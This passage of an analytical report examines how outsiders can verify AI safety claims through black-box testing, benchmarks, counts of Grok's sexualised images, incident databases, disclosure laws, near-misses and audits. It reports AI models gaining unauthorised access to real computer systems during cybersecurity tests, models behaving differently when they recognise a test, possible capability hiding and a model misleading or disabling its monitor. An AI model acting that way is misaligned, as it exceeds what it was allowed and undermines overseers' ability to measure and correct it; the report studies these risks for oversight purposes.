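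A limit on computing capacity would avoid that problem, but better training methods would still make the limit less effective. If researchers halved the computing needed to train a model, a site half the size could train it in the same time. After three such improvements, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do what once took 800,000. The site would look the same from above, so whoever set the limit would need evidence about training methods to know when to lower it.

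## Testing released AI models and counting harms from outside

Once a company releases an AI model, anyone with an account can send it requests and read the replies. Outsiders can also count the harms that people trace to AI systems. Either the model's behaviour or the recorded harms might serve as an outcome variable, as tonnes of methane do for a gas field.

### How black-box testing works

Black-box testing means testing an AI model only by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. To measure how often a chatbot helps with credit card fraud, for example, testers might write 1,000 requests for such help, send them and save the replies. A person, a fixed rule or another AI model then scores each reply. If 20 replies are harmful, the measured rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.1 percent. The model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request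 once and comply with the same request a minute later.

The measured rate of harm depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which tested its model Claude 2 on 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. Four prompts, or 1.2 percent, produced at least one response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual responses, but Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24 percent (one harmful response for each of the four prompts) to 1.2 percent (all five).

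Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found only one harm rate with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that even a reported 0 percent may not mean zero failures, because the developer may have rounded it.

### How many clean trials it takes

A model that fails with probability p on each trial will pass n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives:

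p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in n trials can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same formula to ordinary software and calculates that a bound of one in a billion requires three billion runs without a failure.

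Most public tests are far smaller. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 requests. Passing all of them shows only that a model's failure rate is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520. A test of this size therefore gives good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

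Rare failures matter because so many people use these models. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A failure that affected one in a million of those users each week would affect 1,200 people. If each user sent ten requests a week and one request in a million failed, there would be 12,000 failures a week.

Three million trials are affordable if the replies are short. At an assumed one cent each, they would cost $30,000. Scoring the replies is harder. If the scoring model wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless replies, people would have to check about 3,000 false alarms to find perhaps three real failures.

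The rule also assumes independent trials, but many test sets contain variations on the same few requests. A standard correction is:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of variations in each group, and ρ is how strongly the results within a group agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 requests would give about as much information as 274 independent requests.

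Even a very large test can only bound a model's failure rate for the kinds of request it contains. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still be close to what attackers send. Outsiders usually lack the companies' logs of what people ask their models, so they can't convert a test result into a failure rate for real users.

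Some methods need fewer trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each request is to produce a bad response. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of requests grows, so the researchers could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. A test of 10,000 requests could therefore support a forecast for ten million, provided the later requests are of the same kind.

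Testers can also estimate the chance that the next session will contain a type of failure they have never seen. If six types of failure each appeared exactly once in 3,000 sessions, that chance is roughly 6/3,000, or 0.2 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) checks upper limits on this chance by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from a set of 4,961. The estimate applies to real use only if the sessions resemble it.

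It is much easier for outsiders to refute a claim than to confirm it. One reproducible failure is enough to show that a model does not always refuse.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Companies cite safety benchmarks as evidence that a new model is safer, but a higher score may only mean that the model is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score that combined its results on knowledge and reasoning tests. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

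Many of the rankings were similar to the capability rankings. For MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation with capability was 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings. The capability tests correlated less closely with one another, at about 0.68 on average. A company could therefore train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

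Those models are now old, but researchers have since found the same problem with some benchmarks but not others. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other tests of the same concept. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to pick who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark companies report for new models.

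Refusal tests were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so these tests measure something other than capability. But a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, have similar weaknesses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. It may have scored well partly because it is bad at completing tasks. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, it correctly labelled only 4 percent of the harmless records. R-Judge's main score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe"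 would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight benchmarks and up to 192 models, and concluded that no single safety score could summarise the results. Three traits explained 77 percent of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle requests that are harmful only in context. A benchmark score is therefore a proxy for one kind of behaviour, and its link to real-world harm is assumed.

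### Limits on outside testing

A satellite operator doesn't need a gas company's permission, but a tester usually has to use the AI company's own service. The terms of use often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and the company can close a tester's account. Black-box testing is therefore only partly independent of the company's cooperation. But if anyone can download a model, testers can run it on their own computers and the developer can't stop them.

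Companies can also change a model, or the filters around it, without announcing it, so a test from March may not describe the service in April. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that outsiders can detect some of these changes. They can repeat 40 well-chosen questions and compare the score with an earlier one, or compare the replies to 500 questions with stored replies from the original model. Either method can reveal a change but not the reason for it.

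Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model is more careful during tests than in ordinary use, the measured failure rate will be too low, and more trials of the same kind won't correct it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for unusual patterns of answers and caught at least 80 percent of cases where they had told a model to be selectively overcautious. They also wrongly flagged about 10 percent of normal models. A model that changed its behaviour without such instructions could be harder to catch.

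Outsiders can't send requests to a model that a company uses only internally. Such a model might write the company's software or do its research for months before anyone else can test it, and the company might never release it.

### The Grok images

The best example of outsiders measuring harm from an AI model comes from the many sexualised images posted on the social network X around New Year 2026. Users asked Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to alter photos of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. Outsiders could count them because Grok posted its replies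 publicly.

Several groups did so independently. Bouchaud, who wrote *Grok Unleashed* (2026), worked for the nonprofit AI Forensics, and Conger and colleagues worked for the New York Times. The third group in the table, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is a nonprofit that studies online abuse.

| Who counted | Dates of the images examined | Number examined | What they counted | Share |
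|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | people in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | sexualised images of women | at least 41% |

CCDH drew its sample at random from about 4.6 million images, so each image in the sample stood for about 231 on X. It classified 12,995 images in the sample as sexualised with the help of AI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Multiplying by 231 gives about three million, and sampling error could shift that total by only about 30,000 either way. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which gives an estimate of 23,338. Because that count is so small, its range is proportionally much wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither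 range accounts for images that CCDH misclassified.

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They found 1.8 million sexualised images of women. This is close to CCDH's figure of almost two million for women (The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*), especially since CCDH covered two more days. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours (Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026)). CCDH's average was higher, at about 11,400 an hour, but of the same order of magnitude.

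The number of children is less certain. Bouchaud found 30 images of very young-looking women and girls in minimal attire among 20,000, or 0.15 percent, compared with CCDH's 0.5 percent. Both figures may be right, because most of Bouchaud's images were from before the surge and the two studies counted different categories.

The three million figure is also a count of images, not victims. CCDH counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. It did not examine the original photos or the requests, so it couldn't tell which images Grok had altered, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had consented.

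*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a post from Grok's account in early January admitted "lapses in safeguards". X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times, but X said elsewhere that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The counts are strong evidence that this policy was not working. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The counts don't refute this, because he was describing what he knew and many of the images showed people in bikinis.

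X limited image creation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and on about 14 January it blocked requests to show real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics repeated its measurement and reported in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. But Grok's separate app and website could still produce more explicit images, and outsiders can't count what users make there in private. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the problem had not ended.

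Even the public count depended on access to X. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch's research on such images. Musk had also sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study that used data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026.

Regulators have moved more slowly than researchers. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports, and that in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If X wrote that before the image feature launched, the counts show that the rating became outdated but not that it was wrong when written. The European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December.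 A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect on 2 December (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)).

### Incident databases

Most AI harm doesn't appear on a public account, so researchers also collect reports of it. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts reports from the public, mostly news articles. Its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

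The number of incidents is a poor measure of the amount of harm. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) covers about three million images but is a single entry in the OECD monitor, and an entry about one wrong chatbot answer would count just as much. Its summary, which the monitor marks as AI-generated, also describes all three million images as non-consensual, although CCDH had said it could not determine consent.

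A rising count is hard to interpret because it depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

In this invented example, the count doubles for a different reason in each row after the first:

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| People use AI more | 2 billion | 10 | 1% | 200 |
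| The press pays more attention | 1 billion | 10 | 2% | 200 |
| AI becomes more harmful | 1 billion | 20 | 1% | 200 |

The last column alone doesn't show which of these happened. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled over about the same period, so incidents per ChatGPT user fell by nearly half. The drop isn't evidence that AI became safer, because many incidents involve systems other than ChatGPT and nobody knows what share of harms reached the press.

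To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how often people used each kind of system for each purpose. Companies have much of this information but publish little of it. For the Grok images, outsiders had both the number of sexualised images and the total number posted, so they could report a percentage and later check whether it had fallen.

### Duties to report incidents

New laws require companies to report some incidents themselves. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. These incidents include injury or death caused by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, so the Grok images would probably not qualify.

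The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover images like Grok's.

Both laws depend on the company to notice an incident and decide that it meets the definition. A company that reports no incidents could have had none or could have failed to look for them. The number of reports will also rise as companies learn the rules, much as new federal methods were expected to raise gas producers' reported methane emissions even if actual emissions stayed the same.

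Outsiders will see little of what the companies report. California exempts the individual reports from its public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, combined summary each year. Members of the public can also send reports to the office, but they will not be able to look up whether a company reported a particular incident.

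## Does AI safety have an outcome that outsiders can measure?

Outsiders could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public. But AI companies' most serious claims are about events that have not happened, such as an AI system escaping human control. AI safety may therefore have no outcome for outsiders to measure, or it may have one that companies keep private.

### What made methane and forest clearing checkable

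Four conditions let outsiders check claims about methane and forest clearing. The methane left the site and the clearing was in open view, so nobody needed permission to measure them. Analysts could trace each one to a source and express it in the same unit as the claim, such as tonnes a year. A larger measurement also meant more damage.

Any one of these can be missing. A regional methane map, for example, measures the right gas in the right unit, but analysts can't use it to single out one producer.

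| Quantity | In open view? | Tied to a source? | Same unit as the claim? | Grows with the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane from a gas site | yes | often | yes | yes |
| Soy on newly cleared forest | yes | to a farm, but not to a buyer | yes | yes |
| Sexualised images that Grok posted | yes | yes | roughly | yes |
| Computing capacity of a data centre | partly | to a site, but not always to its user | only if the claim is about capacity | no |
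| Chance of an AI catastrophe | no | no | no, because nobody can observe it | yes |

### The argument that AI safety has no such quantity

The case against outside checks on AI safety has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To check a company's claim without its cooperation, outsiders need a quantity that meets these conditions.
2. The gravest AI safety claims concern events that have not happened, so they are claims about probabilities.
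3. Nothing that leaves an AI company measures those probabilities.
4. Outsiders therefore cannot check these claims without the company's cooperation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that outsiders lack access. It argues that published information can't justify trust in the leading AI companies, because many of the details that matter are confidential and need an expert to interpret them. This would apply even if someone inside the company could measure the risk exactly.

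These events include loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition from an international safety report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that one is unlikely. Suppose one analyst puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 20. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.9 percent on the first estimate and 95 percent on the second, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.05, although the estimates differ fiftyfold. Ten such years would favour the first by a factor of 1.65, but nobody will have ten years of evidence about one AI model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for example, upgraded its Fable 5.1 model about ten weeks after publishing the safety documentation for it.

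### Satellite checks also use other people's records

The cattle studies show that the first premise requires more independence than satellite checks have. Researchers could map clearing on a ranch from space, but they needed transit permits from state agencies to connect the ranch to a slaughterhouse. If that still counts as an outside check, a check on an AI company could also use records that someone else holds, such as a cloud provider's bills or a customer's logs.

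This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. The permits recorded only cattle movements, and it took satellite measurements of cleared forest to link those movements to harm. A customer's logs could similarly show what a model did for that customer, but no third party has a record of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe.

### Many safety claims are about the present

Companies also make claims about what their models do now, such as how often they refuse harmful requests, and outsiders can test these claims on a released model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that AI is well suited to such testing because an auditor can easily send a system many requests. The paper goes too far in calling the results guaranteed to match real behaviour, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and a company may change its filters afterwards. Still,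 harm that a model does today matters whatever later models do, and the argument's conclusion is false for claims about such harm.

The second premise still holds because it covers only the gravest claims. Judging those claims from how models behave now requires assuming that present behaviour predicts the behaviour of more capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The fact that a chatbot almost never helps with fraud is little evidence about whether its successor, working unsupervised for days, would disable the software that monitors it.

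A model's present behaviour can still be evidence against a low estimate of risk. The *Risk Report* argues that misalignment, meaning a model acting on goals its developers did not intend, poses little risk. Its argument relies partly on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they can hide and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. An outsider who caught a released model hiding a strong capability would weaken the first claim and therefore the case for a low estimate.

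### Near-misses as precursors

Other industries also have to estimate the risk of accidents that have rarely or never happened. One way is to study precursors, which are events that could have led to a disaster if other protections had also failed. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that US nuclear regulators require plants to report many such events, even those that were far from causing harm, and proposes a similar system for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes other researchers who use incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation as a model.

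When engineers know the steps from a precursor to a disaster, they can calculate:

accidents per year = precursors per year × chance that all remaining protections fail

If a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and its backup cooling fails in one of every 1,000 of those losses, the expected rate is one accident in 10,000 years. Engineers can check this estimate without waiting that long by counting power losses and testing the backup cooling.

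AI had several near-misses in 2026. In one, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

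In July, Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left the models connected.

Break-ins like these reach computers outside the company, but an owner who notices an intruder may not be able to tell which model, or whose, was responsible. Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of a model's work, which turned up the three incidents. That first search was incomplete, and a fourth incident emerged in August, after staff found more transcripts while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481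 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The rate of near-misses depends on the denominator, just as methane intensity does. Nine in 43 runs is 21 percent, three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The last rate is so low partly because the models had no opportunity for a break-in in most of those transcripts. The first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for closer review. To compare two companies or two years, researchers would need to know how many opportunities the models had.

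Published reports don't record enough to estimate how often AI agents get out of control. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found this gap in all the material it examined. It proposes a standard record for every attempt, including attempts that a safeguard blocked.

The other half of the calculation is harder, because nobody knows how a break-in during a test could lead to a catastrophe. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which recommends nuclear power as a model for AI law, acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents partly on recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal and partly on motivated reasoning, in which the models may have explained away signs that the internet was real. At the end of August, Anthropic had not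 yet established whether the models knew it was real. A model that breaks into a computer by mistake and one that does so knowingly could lead to different disasters, which would require different protections.

Safeguards can also fail together. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that failures in complex systems depend on how the system is built and are not random. If two safeguards each fail one time in 100, independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. If a single flaw disables both one time in 1,000, they fail together at least ten times as often. A model skilled enough to escape a test environment may also be able to mislead its monitor.

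Near-misses have already changed one company's estimate of risk. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and changed the rating to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic could decide whether to raise or lower the estimate, but it had no way to calculate by how much.

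The third premise is therefore right for now. With better records of near-misses, people could partly measure the risk from failures whose causes they understand, but companies would hold most of those records.

### A methane satellite that sees only chosen wells

Suppose a gas company has 100 wells, ten of which leak. A satellite could detect every leak, but it is allowed to observe only 20 wells, chosen by the company. The company picks 20 sound ones, and the satellite finds no methane. The measurement is accurate, but it gives no information about the other 80 wells. If the satellite's operators had picked 20 wells at random, they would have had about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one leak.

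Brundage and colleagues call the corresponding mistake in AI "portfolio blindness". An auditor examines a company's best-known or best-behaved system and treats it as typical, but doesn't examine a riskier one, such as a research model that only employees use. The riskier model's behavior is measurable, but the auditor has no access to the model.

Even a satellite that can observe every well can't show whether a well that has never leaked will blow out next year, because there is no gas to measure. Engineers could estimate the chance from pressure readings and from the history of similar wells, some of which did blow out. There is no such history of AI catastrophes, so auditors with full access to an AI company would have difficulty estimating the chance of one, as the company itself does.

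The argument's conclusion is therefore correct about the most serious claims but incomplete, because those probabilities would not be measurable even with cooperation. Outsiders could check many of the less serious claims if they had access.

### Five claims from one company

Anthropic has made claims of five common kinds, and outside reviewers have examined some of them. Four are in the *System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. The fifth, about safeguards, is in Anthropic's announcement of the next version, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

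| Claim | Can outsiders measure it? | Can auditors with access check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates: Fable 5.1's filters wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch | yes, if they tested Fable 5 at launch | yes |
| No dangerous capability: the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | no | partly |
| Safeguards in place: Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards | only on the public service | yes |
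| Framework followed: Anthropic tested the model's risks as its own policies set out | no | yes |
| Low catastrophic risk: the risk from misalignment is low | no | no, though they can check the reasoning |

Outsiders can count how many harmless questions about biology and computer security Fable 5.1 blocks, but the claim compares that number with how many Fable 5 blocked at launch. Unless someone asked Fable 5 the same questions then, only Anthropic's records can show whether the claim is true.

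Outsiders can't test the weapons claim on Fable, because a blocked request doesn't show what the model could have answered. Mythos blocks less, but Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to it. Auditors could ask specialists to seek dangerous help from an unfiltered model. If they got none, the model might lack the ability, or the specialists might not have found the right way to ask. Anthropic says it holds its own judgement "with some uncertainty".

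An earlier failure shows that testing the public service can't confirm that safeguards are in place everywhere. According to a headline in The Next Web, Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed. Someone testing the public chatbot during those months could have found every filter working.

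Auditors can compare a company's policy with its records. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had extensive data for this review that was not available to outsiders.

Even a true claim that a company followed its framework perfectly is a claim about process. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and concluded that an organisation can complete its safety processes in full and still cause a catastrophe.

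The claim of low catastrophic risk is the furthest from a measurement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Reviewers can ask whether the evidence supports such a rating. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that another risk, from automated research, was very low. This finding concerns Anthropic's argument and does not establish the size of the risk.

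### Audits with inside access

In early 2024, outside audits of the leading models were mostly black-box, as far as the public knew. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this with two deeper kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors study a model's internal workings and retrain it, which can bring out harmful abilities it doesn't normally show. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the company's own test results, so auditors can trace a fault to a decision by the developers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing, but only as the minimum an audit needs, so the two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests.

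Brundage and colleagues turn the depth of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | weeks to a few months, with requests to several versions of one system and some internal documents | abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
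| AAL-2 | months, with partial access to the models' workings, decision records and staff interviews | systems they did not sample, and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | years, with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | continuous, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | entirely new ways of cheating | several million dollars a year |

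In January 2026 they thought that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and that AAL-4 might be possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Higher levels mainly help auditors rule out deception. Even the sample finding for AAL-4 is that a company has complied with agreed restrictions, and it doesn't include the probability of a catastrophe.

Anthropic's auditors gained much deeper access during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, on the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to that of employees. The company said it could not publish everything itself because some information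 was commercially sensitive or useful to criminals.

The public still sees little of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this material could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that evidence was missing. Readers have to trust METR because they cannot redo its analysis the way a second analyst can redo a map of soy fields.

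Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about authority is the strongest, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR has still criticised Anthropic's reports in public, but it is less clear what would happen if it reached a conclusion that threatened an important product.

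Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have agreed with the White House to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

### Disclosure laws and metered computing

A law can require a company to give access that it is not free to withdraw. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a law under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify that evidence. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

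But a company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed, such as the fourth break-in or the missing filters. Reporting duties can also discourage companies from making claims. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that the events a company must report depend on the claims in its own safety case, and acknowledges that this would give companies a reason to claim as little as possible.

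A law cannot supply a missing measurement either. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it is enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone would still have to estimate that risk to apply the test.

Metering computing could help when an AI company chooses which models auditors see, as an oil and gas company might choose which wells are measured. Brundage and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for tracking a company's use of its chips to verify that it used them as described. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which can provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If it accounts for 65 million, auditors can ask about the other 7 million, enough to keep almost 10,000 chips busy all month. The chips may have been idle or under repair, or the company may have trained a model that it didn't mention.

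Estimates from satellite images are too rough to reveal a gap of 10 percent, so the meters would have to be installed inside the data centre, either with the company's consent or because a law requires it. Brundage and colleagues warn that compute accounting is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take the company's figures on trust. If compute accounting worked, auditors would know whether they had seen every large model, but they would still have to test a newly discovered model to learn what it could do.
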